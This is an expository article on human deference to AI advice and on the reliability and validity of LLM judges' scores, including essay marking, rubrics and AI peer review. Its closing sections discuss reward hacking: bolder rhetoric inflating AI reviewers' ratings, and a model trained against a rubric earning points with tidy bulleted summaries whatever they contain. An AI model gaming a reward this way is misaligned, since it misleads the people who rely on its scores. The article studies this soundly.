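Unhedged prose raised agreement with the AI by 22 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 10. It also seems to have discouraged people from checking. Those without AI reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw the unhedged answers. The AI did no better than chance, so it didn't deserve this deference, although the same behaviour would have helped people using a more accurate search engine.

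The first-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy. The impersonal hedges conveyed much the same doubt, but their effects were smaller and could be due to chance.

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right, without showing them a confidence figure from the model. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and the rest with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

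The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shown one of each, a participant would have given the right answer the higher estimate about 54% of the time with long explanations and about 57% with the bare statements, compared with 50% by guessing. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. A newer model's long explanations might include better evidence, but a reader who responds only to length couldn't tell whether they did.

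In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer, though the models were right only about half the time. Participants knew so little about the subjects that they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

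People who have to write something can adopt the AI's prose. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans, some after receiving advice from an AI. A quarter of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of those written without. A teacher who pastes a model's comments into a student's report defers in the same way, whatever mark the teacher gives.

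These experiments on prose show that words alone can produce strong deference, but none included a numerical version of the same advice. An 81% rate of agreement on yes-or-no questions can't be compared with an error of 1.58 points on a mark out of ten.

### What people say and what they do

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Stated trust* is what people report when asked, and *reliance* is how much they use the advice. In the medical experiment, participants who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw none, and they reported less willingness to use it (2.91 compared with 3.25). But the two groups rated its trustworthiness almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.90 out of 5, so a study that measured only trustworthiness would have missed the hedges' effect.

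Warren and colleagues measured stated trust and other impressions, but their participants had no decision to make. Even if percentages lowered trust slightly, they could still have a strong influence on what people do, or none at all. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. The 19 teachers in the study valued an AI's written feedback but distrusted its automated marking. This doesn't show that teachers defer more to an AI's words, because the Greek teachers also had a low opinion of AI marking and were still influenced by its harsh mistakes.

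Attitudes can still predict who will defer. Beck and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes to AI and, a week later, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors, while people who favoured automation accepted too many wrong figures. A school could therefore expect its more sceptical teachers to correct an AI's marks more reliably, but it could not use an attitude survey to measure how much its teachers, including the sceptics, were deferring.

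Relying more on an AI can also improve decisions. Carvalho, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied people who judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. Those with AI help were more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the AI by itself, so they would have done better by following it every time. An experiment comparing numbers with words therefore has to measure accuracy as well as how far people move towards the advice.

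### An experiment that could settle the question

A registered trial comes close to the missing comparison. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 1,500 teachers and divide them equally between three conditions. One group would mark student work without AI, another would see an AI's suggested grade, and the third would see the same grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggested grades would be wrong, to test whether a reason helps teachers reject bad advice.

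The team planned to finish collecting data in November 2025, but the registry entry contains no results, and Monash Business School mentions none in its August 2026 account of the team's work. The results would show the effect of adding a reason to a number, but not whether the number is more persuasive than the reason, because no group sees the reason alone.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a second trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, with a planned sample of 3,000 teachers. One third would mark a script without AI, one third would use an ordinary chatbot, and the rest would use an assistant that the researchers had made either fair or harsh. The trial could show whether harsh advice is still especially influential when teachers can question the AI, but it doesn't compare numbers with words either.

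A decisive experiment would vary both the source and the format of the advice. Teachers would first read the bus essay and mark it themselves. Each would then see either a mark of 7.8 or a verdict in words, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and mark the essay again. The researchers could calculate the weight on advice in each of the four groups.

The hard part is making the words equivalent to the number. The comment that the traffic claim "is based on a single city" might alert teachers to a fault they had missed, and they would then be right to change their mark whoever pointed it out. A bare verdict such as "a good essay, not quite excellent" is a fairer match for a bare 7.8. The researchers could ask other teachers beforehand what mark each verdict implied, and choose a verdict for which the average answer was 7.8. As in the lottery experiment, they could also ask each participant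 afterwards how they had understood it. If a teacher started at 6.0, took the verdict to mean 7.5 and ended at 6.6, the weight on advice would be 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. Two further groups could see the same reasons, one with the mark and the other with the verdict, to test whether the format still matters when people have reasons to assess.

Suppose the results looked like this:

| Source | Weight on the 7.8 | Weight on the verbal verdict |
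|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| AI | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The AI's number would then have 0.20 more weight than its words, and the colleague's number would have 0.05 more than the colleague's words. The difference, 0.15, would be the extra advantage that numbers have only when they come from an AI. If the AI's verbal verdict had a weight of 0.45 instead, that extra advantage would disappear. People would defer more to the AI than to the colleague in either format, but using a number would add no more weight for the AI than for the colleague.

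This extra advantage is a difference between two differences, so detecting it takes about four times as many teachers as detecting an equally large average difference between the two sources. The researchers should record how sure teachers are of their first mark. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. To find out whether teachers were right to defer, the experiment would need many essays with trusted marks, and advice that was sometimes right, sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient.

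If numbers influence people mainly through anchoring, as the psychological view holds, the 7.8 should influence teachers more than the verdict does, whether a colleague or an AI gave them. If people trust numbers because they seem free of personal judgment, as the historical view holds, telling teachers that a machine produced the 7.8 should increase its influence. But a machine's verbal verdict may seem just as impersonal, and then removing the number would do little to reduce deference.

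## Do a model's ratings measure what they name?

How far a teacher should adjust their own mark towards a model's 7.8 depends on how reliable and valid the model's marks are. Reliability is easier to check because it doesn't require a correct mark to compare with.

### Repeats, order and wording

The simplest check is to repeat a request and see whether the model's answer changes. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, did this with Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three models that return a choice or a score without writing any text. The models judged 9,000 items for humour, helpfulness or summary quality. When the request was identical, Jev and Clef Flash changed their choice between two texts about 2% to 3% of the time, and Perplexity Decider almost never did. Repeated scores differed on average by 1.4% of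 the scale or less.

Models that answer consistently when a request is repeated can still change their answers when an irrelevant detail changes. Agrawal and Mamidi added a made-up claim that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, and told the models to judge only the texts. When they swapped the two percentages, Perplexity Decider changed its choice of the funnier text in 40.4% of pairs, compared with 0.08% when the request was repeated unchanged. Clef Flash contradicted itself in 67.7% of pairs, picking the same answer when asked which of two was more helpful and, separately, which was less helpful.

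The order of the answers also affects a judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reversed the order of two answers on a deliberately difficult benchmark. The smallest judge tested, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32.0% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, changed its verdict 14.7% of the time. If one answer is better, a judge that changes its verdict must have been wrong at least once.

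The exact wording of the request may matter less than the choice of model. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mokski, Shleifer and a co-author tried 100 versions of one rating prompt, from a 32-word telegram to 563 words of mock Shakespeare, with little effect on the results. In their own baseball surveys, Hong and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell the model to look for an overall verdict first and not to over-penalise isolated complaints. The share of ratings within one point of the fan's rose from 67% to 69%. Using the new prompt with a smaller model, GPT 4.1-mini, cut exact matches from 39% to 20%.

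If a teacher asks the model for a mark five times and averages the results, this reduces random scatter but doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Yang and colleagues found that a single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time and a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time, because the five votes were usually wrong about the same items. Five marks for the bus essay would likewise share any preference the model has for long essays.

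### The choice of scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed decimals. They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. If a model always marked exactly one point higher than the students, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but the intraclass correlation would be lower.

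| Scale | Agreement between students and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. But the lead over 0–100 was small. For GPT-4o, the model whose ratings agreed most with the students', agreement was 0.816 on 0–5 and 0.810 on 0–100. The best scale also depended on the task: 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences were, and 0–10 for judging open-ended answers. These results are a good reason to test a scale before using it, but only weak support for using 0–5 on every task.

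A model's scores on one scale don't always convert to the scores it gives on another, the way inches convert to centimetres. They nearly did for similarity and toxicity. For open-ended answers, the agreement between a model's own scores on the three scales ranged from 0.868 for Meta's Llama to 0.479 for a small Mistral model. When agreement is that low, a score of 4 out of 5 does not mean that the model would have given the same answer 8 out of 10.

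Even on the best scale, the models' average score differed from the students' average by 11% of the range. That is more than a point on a mark out of ten, so the decimal in a score like 7.8 adds little information.

### A few favourite values

Models also tend not to use the whole scale. Hong and colleagues describe work by Licht and others, who asked models to score political texts. They found that the scores clustered around a few values (*bunching*) and that their distribution did not match that of reference scores built from people's comparisons of pairs of texts.

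Suppose a model marks five essays twice, and experienced teachers have already agreed on a mark for each.

| Essay | Teachers' mark | Model, first run | Model, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| B | 5.5 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| C | 6.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| D | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| E | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The model's marks change by 0.1 on average between runs, which is large given that its first-run marks span only 0.4 points. The teachers' marks span 5 points, so each tenth of a point in the model's marks has to represent 1.25 points of quality. Four of the five essays received 7.8 in one run or the other, although the teachers' marks for those four range from 4.0 to 7.5, so the decimal in the model's marks is mostly noise here.

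*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Seven models scored the political risk discussed in company calls with financial analysts. Two of the models, from Anthropic and Alibaba, gave exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five found some risk in 12% to 42% of them. The two models' scores were almost perfectly consistent but could not be used to distinguish one company from another.

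### The same text, scored by seven models

Political risk was one of thirteen measures in that study. Boustanifar and Mansouri used 1,946 calls that large American companies held in 2024, and gave every model the same transcripts, definitions, scales and instructions. The models only had to characterise the text, not predict anything.

The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52, where 1 means they put the calls in the same order. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on.

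| Measure | Average rank correlation between models | Share of variation due to agreed differences between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34% |

On average, another 33% of the variation arose because some models consistently gave higher scores than others. The remaining 32% arose because the models differed in how they scored particular calls.

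Vague concepts explain only part of this. The specificity ratio is the share of words that give specifics such as names, dates and sums of money. Measuring it only requires counting, yet the models agreed on it less than on any other measure. One model typically found 12 such items in a call and another found 100. The models' word counts for the transcript ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than double it. Using the true word count instead doubled the correlation to 0.47.

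Models can apply different definitions of a concept that requires interpretation. In a 2024 call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen scored it 0.00, though its explanation also mentioned the tariffs. The explanations suggest that the models differed on whether tariffs count as political risk, a question the reader can settle. With only the scores, a reader would probably think that one model had overlooked the passage.

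Disagreement between models might be useful if it showed that a text was ambiguous. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether financial analysts or investors disagreed more after calls that divided the models, and found no sign that they did. The check is indirect, because analysts disagree about earnings and share prices, and they could all agree about those while differing over a manager's integrity.

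The choice of model can change a study's conclusions. The researchers tested whether each model's scores were related to share returns around the call. For climate risk, the estimated effect ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 depending on the model. Only Qwen's was statistically significant, so a study that used any of the other six would have reported no link between talk of climate risk and returns. Some of that spread could be chance. The difference between models is clearer for sentiment, where all seven showed a significant positive effect but a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the effects were equal.

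These were inexpensive models from 2025, of the kind that researchers use for large jobs. On a sample of 250 calls, the September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google agreed more than their predecessors had. The correlation between their scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio, from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment. Agreement improved most where it had been lowest, but two current models can still rank the same companies quite differently.

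### Does the score change when the quality does?

Seven models could agree perfectly and still all be measuring length. Chen and colleagues tested their two conditions for a valid judge by making small edits to sentences, some of which changed the meaning and some of which did not. Their judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence allowed. Suppose the bus essay contains the sentence "In the city studied, free buses may have reduced car traffic." An editor can make it overreach in two ways:

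- widening its *scope*, as in "In European cities, free buses may have reduced car traffic"
- raising its *strength*, as in "In the city studied, free buses clearly reduced car traffic"

Other edits, such as reordering the clauses, should make no difference. Three people compared the versions without knowing which was edited, and decided whether it claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers used only edits on which a majority gave the expected answer, 246 that changed the claim and 96 that did not. This keeps the test from comparing one model's opinion with another's.

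*Invariance* is the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same. *Sensitivity* is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. A judge that gave every sentence 7.8 would have an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would have an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two measures would give both of these useless judges 0.5.

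Chen and colleagues asked seven models for scores and converted them into verdicts with a cut-off. They chose each model's cut-off so that its verdicts held after at least 90% of harmless edits (invariance). This made it possible to compare how often the models' verdicts changed after edits that altered the claim (sensitivity). Average invariance was 94.5%, but average sensitivity was only 31.9%.

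Meaningful edits changed the judges' verdicts about six times as often as harmless ones, but the judges still missed most of the overreaching. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were more sensitive to wider scope (0.383 on average) than to greater strength (0.262). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

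None of the seven models was among the strongest available, and the test covered only single sentences and one kind of fault. A judge may also have lowered its score slightly without crossing the cut-off. The invariance figure of 0.945, however, is probably too high, because it covers formatting, word order and register but not length, the property critics of LLM judges worry about most. The researchers had meant to include padding among the harmless edits, but phrases such as "as is well known" added a claim of their own. Even after they fixed this, the three readers could not agree on whether the longer versions had the same meaning, so the researchers dropped those versions.

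### Numbers already in the prompt

Numbers can anchor models much as they anchor people. Agrawal and Mamidi told their three models that an earlier automated judge had given a text either the top or the bottom rating, then compared the resulting scores. The table gives the difference in points on a 100-point scale.

| What the model rated | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
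| Humour of headlines | 2.5 | 2.1 | 19.1 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 11.8 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Relevance of summaries | 5.2 | 0.8 | 10.3 |

The two earlier ratings were at opposite ends of the scale, so a difference of 19.1 means that the score moved 19% as far as the anchor did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, people's estimates moved about 36% as far. The researchers had made up the earlier ratings, and the models had the text itself to judge. Some movement towards an earlier rating might be sensible if it came from a real judge, because it could then be evidence about the text.

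If someone types "I gave this essay 6, what would you give it?", the model's mark may partly reflect the 6. Averaging the two marks would then help less, because the model's mark would not be fully independent.

Epstein (2026) found in *Thumb on the scale* that a number in the prompt can also make a judge more consistent. The study borrowed its method from wargames, in which a referee sets the difficulty of each move and a die roll determines whether it succeeds. Two AI referees, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled on 378 moves by setting the number that a 20-sided die had to reach. In one procedure the referee could adjust a number proposed by a rulebook, and in the other it chose the number alone. Epstein then repeated the rulings with the same dice rolls.

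The second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the model had the rulebook's number to start from, and 14% to 16% when it did not. A one-point shift in the target changes the outcome for one face of the die, or 5% of rolls, so the target moved by an average of about one point with the rulebook's number and three points without it.

Epstein expected an anchored referee's rulings to vary less and wanted to know by how much. The comparison doesn't show how much the rulebook's number influenced the rulings, or which rulings were right. If the number is bad, an anchored judge will be wrong more consistently. For example, if a school showed a model each student's previous mark, the new marks might be steadier but depend less on the new essay.

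### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that its ratings match those of human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues call this *convergent validity*, in which a new measure is presumed valid if it correlates with an accepted one. The argument works only if the human ratings are sound and the model agrees with them for the right reasons.

A model can match people's judgments by relying on the same superficial cues. Chen and colleagues built predictors that could see only features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested them on public collections of paired answers used to validate judges. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best on a set of human votes. On another benchmark, whose designers had tried to stop judges from favouring long answers, choosing the shorter answer was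 right 59.7% of the time. A judge that agrees with 67% of human votes may therefore be assessing the content of the answers, or may be relying on little more than these superficial features.

High agreement is also easy to reach when most ratings are alike. About half of the baseball fans in Hong and colleagues' surveys gave their game a 9 or a 10. A program that always answered "9" without reading the comments would be within one point for all of those fans and for everyone who gave an 8, so the model's 69% is less impressive than it sounds. The model did much better on clearly positive comments (83% to 86%) than on comments that mentioned only problems (42% to 44%).

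It also matters which people the model agrees with. Agrawal and Mamidi compared Jev's scores for the relevance of news summaries with ratings from experts and crowd workers. The correlation was 0.597 with the experts' ratings and 0.061 with the crowd workers'. A developer with ratings from only one group would call Jev promising or useless, depending on which group it was.

Those summaries come from SummEval, a collection that many studies have used to validate LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the models in these studies were often given a different task from the human raters. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and used a written definition of fluency to score each from 1 to 5. Later studies had models score one summary at a time from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or choose between two summaries. One study used its own definition of fluency and another gave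 none. Even if the models' scores correlate with the human scores, the models and the human raters may not be rating the same thing.

Agreement on a total can hide disagreement about individual cases. In another part of Epstein's experiment, a panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone would have produced. The number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 outcomes moved one way and 16 moved the other.

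### Reliability statistics that describe the essays

Statisticians developed *classical test theory* to assess exams taken by people, and researchers now apply its formulas to LLM judges. One of them is the share-of-variance measure of reliability:

reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

Suppose a model's marks have an error variance of 1. In a mixed class, where the true quality of the essays has a variance of 4, the model's reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. In a selective class, where the essays are more alike and their true quality has a variance of 1, its reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The model is equally accurate in both classes, but only the first result would pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

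Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, used answers whose correct scores were known to demonstrate a related problem. Each answer to a science question contained some of the ten points on a checklist, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had to identify which ones. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common statistic that is high when answers that satisfy one point on the list tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20 as the model, so the 0.522 can't be taken as a measure of the model's reliability.

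In simulations, Zhu kept the model's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a measure of reliability, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Because reliability depends partly on which texts the model scores, Zhu objects to a paper by Choi and colleagues that treats a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge.

The same caution applies to evidence against models. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, found that Google's Gemini was poor at distinguishing between the 246 articles it graded. All of them came from three top journals, so there may not have been much difference to detect.

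Zhu's alternative is to count the judge's mistakes. The model wrongly credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present, so a teacher can expect generous marking. These error rates also depend less on how varied the class is. But calculating them requires correct answers to compare with, which nobody has for most essays.

### Where ratings hold up

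Claude graded generously in Zhu's experiment, but its totals had a correlation of 0.921 with the correct totals. Each checklist point was a specific statement that an answer either made or didn't make. Li and colleagues' study of scales shows how much the task matters. This table gives the agreement between the models' average scores and the students' on the 0–5 scale.

| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
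| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 |
| Quality of open-ended answers | 0.517 |

The overall figure of 0.853 does not show this divide. Disagreement among people does not fully explain the weaker results. When the students scored summaries, their average had a reliability of 0.930, compared with 0.573 for the models' average. The students shared a fairly stable view of what made a summary good, while the models' scores were much less consistent with one another. Because the raters were graduate students, the high figures do not establish that models agree with experts, though Loru and colleagues' comparison of ratings for news outlets suggests that they sometimes can.

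Rankings are often more dependable than the scores behind them. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced a four-level humour scale with a seven-level one, Jev's ratings fell by an average of 7.6% of the scale. But its ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.963 with its original ones across all the tasks and formats they tried. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the averages of the seven models' ratings ranked calls reliably, by a standard of 0.80, on ten of the thirteen measures, but the scores themselves met that standard on only five.

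A teacher can therefore use a model whose marks are all 0.8 too low to find the weakest essays in a class, but a school with a pass mark of 7.5 can't rely on it, because the bus essay's 7.8 would become 7.0 and fail. Clef Flash's rankings of summaries had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 across the different formats, which is high enough to separate good summaries from poor ones, but summaries ranked close together can still change places.

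## Does a rubric make a model's score objective?

A rubric replaces one overall mark with a weighted average of marks for separate criteria, such as argument, evidence and style. Someone has to choose the criteria and weights and describe what each score means. For evidence, a 9 might require several independent sources, while a 4 might mean there is only a single weak one. In many rubrics for testing AI systems, an answer gets 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it doesn't.

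The main argument for a rubric is that other people can inspect and dispute the parts of the judgment. A student who gets 6 for evidence knows what to appeal against, and a parent who thinks style counts for too much can say so. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives a similar reason for using rubrics to train AI models. Nobody can see what the judge means by quality from a single overall score, whereas people can read a list of criteria. A rubric also uses a formula to combine the scores, and Dawes found that people are bad at combining what they notice.

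### What the arithmetic leaves open

Suppose the teacher is comparing the bus essay with an essay about trams. The model has already scored both on each criterion, and the school is choosing between two sets of weights. The first gives argument 50%, evidence 30% and style 20%. The second gives argument 30%, evidence 30% and style 40%.

| Essay | Argument | Evidence | Style | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 30/30/40 |
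|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Trams | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

The bus essay wins with the first set of weights and loses with the second, although the judgments about the essays are the same. It is two points better on argument and two points worse on style, so it wins whenever argument has the larger weight. The formula doesn't determine which should count for more, and a debating class and a language class could reasonably disagree about that.

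Choosing the criteria involves the same kind of discretion. If the school splits style into grammar and vocabulary and weights all four criteria equally, style rises from a third of the total to half.

The model or teacher also has to judge each criterion. A stricter marker might give the bus essay 4 for evidence instead of 6 because its evidence comes from a single city. With the 50/30/20 weights, that would reduce the essay's total from 7.9 to 7.3 and eliminate its lead. Even people can apply the same written criteria differently. In *ICLE++* (2026), a project in which people scored essays on several qualities, some annotators gave a high score if an essay satisfied one component of a criterion, while others required all of them.

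### Essays marked by criterion

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared models' marks with human marks on three large collections of student essays. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks) / (average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

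A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five models. The researchers gave it either the names of the criteria or full descriptions of each level.

| What the model marked | Kappa with names only | Kappa with full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cohesion | 0.57 | 0.41 |
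| Syntax | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The full rubric text helped when the model gave one overall mark, but usually made its marks on separate criteria worse. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. But the overall marks and the criterion marks come from different essays by different students, so the table doesn't prove that overall marking is easier.

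Much of the disagreement about grammar arose because the model marked more strictly than the teachers. With names only, its grammar marks were on average 1.04 points lower than theirs on a scale from 1 to 5. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that adding a point to every grammar mark would raise the kappa from 0.20 to nearly 0.5. A school could estimate such a correction from a small number of essays that teachers had also marked. The correction would make the model's grammar marks more useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model or the teachers had the right standard.

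In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), models that had the official rubric still agreed poorly with people. The kappa between two human markers of school essays was 0.72, but none of six models from the GPT and Llama families exceeded 0.30 with either marker. The models gave marks that were too high to short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question, and too low to well-developed essays with small language errors. Yet their comments generally matched their marks, with more criticism for low-scoring essays and more praise for high-scoring ones. A student who asks why they got a low mark will therefore probably get a consistent explanation, even if experienced teachers would reject both the mark and the reasons.

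A weighted total can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, then combined the marks using the university's weights. The average totals were often close to the human ones, but marks for individual criteria and individual essays differed widely. In one case the gap was 40 marks out of 100, according to Times Higher Education.

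Suppose the teacher agrees with the bus essay's original scores of 9 for argument, 6 for evidence and 8 for style, which gave an overall score of 7.8. Another model could score the same essay 7, 8 and 9, for an overall 7.9, while giving a high score to evidence that the teacher thought was thin.

ChatGPT's marks also bunched towards the middle, with weak essays marked too high and strong ones too low. Only one academic had marked each essay, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's quirks. ChatGPT was fairly consistent when it marked the same essay five times, with a typical standard deviation of between 1.7 and 5.9 marks on a criterion.

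Newer models bunch their marks too. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on psychology essays from three British universities, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers had 100 essays marked again over five days, Claude and Gemini gave identical marks at least 98% of the time. But the three models' combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human mark for only 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers often disagree too, and by another measure, agreement between the models and the human mark at Cambridge was close to what the researchers would expect between two people.

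A more detailed rubric did not reliably help these models. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tested 27 prompts on 153 of the essays. The prompts contained no rubric, a summary of it or the full text, and also varied in other ways. The amount of detail made a large difference to Gemini's accuracy but no clear difference to GPT's or Claude's. At one university, the best and worst combinations of model and prompt both included the full rubric. The worst combination at each university was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark.

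Other studies are more favourable to detailed rubrics. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies and finds that models tended to agree more with human raters when they had a detailed rubric and example essays. Kay and his co-authors think the wording matters, because a model may struggle to tell "excellent" from "outstanding". A rubric level that requires two independent sources gives it something definite to look for.

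### A rubric for diabetes treatment

A rubric can improve a model's scores considerably when it supplies information the model would not otherwise use. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four models recommend diabetes treatments for 16 fictional patients. The same models then scored the recommendations from 0 to 100 on seven questions, with and without a list of what a good answer for that patient should contain. Three senior diabetes specialists had checked the lists.

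The average scores on the seven questions all fell between 74 and 78 without the lists and ranged from 27 to 66 with them. The scores for each question were also much more spread out with the lists. Recommendations from models that could consult reference documents should have been better, and the lists made the scoring gap between these and the other recommendations 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. Part of that increase may have occurred simply because the lists follow the American Diabetes Association's guidelines, and models with reference documents were more likely to include the expected guideline points.

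The lists also revealed differences between the judge models that scoring without lists had largely hidden. Averaged over both methods, Google's Gemma 4 gave scores 13 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. So the rubric made the scores more informative, but a hospital using it would still have to choose which model applies it.

### Peer review

Reviewers of research papers also score separate qualities, such as soundness and contribution, alongside an overall rating. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a paper's writing style affects the ratings that AI models give it. They had two models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions in several styles, with instructions to keep the methods, results and scientific meaning unchanged. Five AI reviewers then rated the 4,200 manuscripts. The table gives the average change in a paper's overall rating.

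| What the rewrite changed | Rewritten with more of it | Rewritten with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the framing | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Fancier language hardly affected the scores, but bolder presentation of the same results did. The largest average increase for any combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions was 0.93 points. Scoring separate criteria did not isolate the influence of style, because changes in the overall rating appeared mainly in the contribution score with some reviewers and mainly in the soundness score with others.

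The rewriting models could alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results, so some versions may have differed in more than style. The experiment also didn't test human reviewers, who might be just as easily impressed.

The instructions to the reviewer affected the scores more than the papers' writing style did. Telling the models to review strictly lowered the overall rating by 1.36 points on average, but did not consistently make them more or less sensitive to style. If a conference used the same strict instructions for every paper, the ranking might change little, but far fewer papers would reach a fixed pass mark, even though the papers and the qualities being scored were the same.

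### Training a model to satisfy the list

AI developers also use rubrics as training targets. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Computers can check answers directly in mathematics or programming, but for medical advice, developers often have a second model grade each answer against a rubric and use the total as the score.

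A rubric's flaws matter much more when it is used to train a model than when it is used to mark an essay once, because training can repeat any easy way of earning points thousands of times. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how a model could satisfy "well-organized" on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contained.

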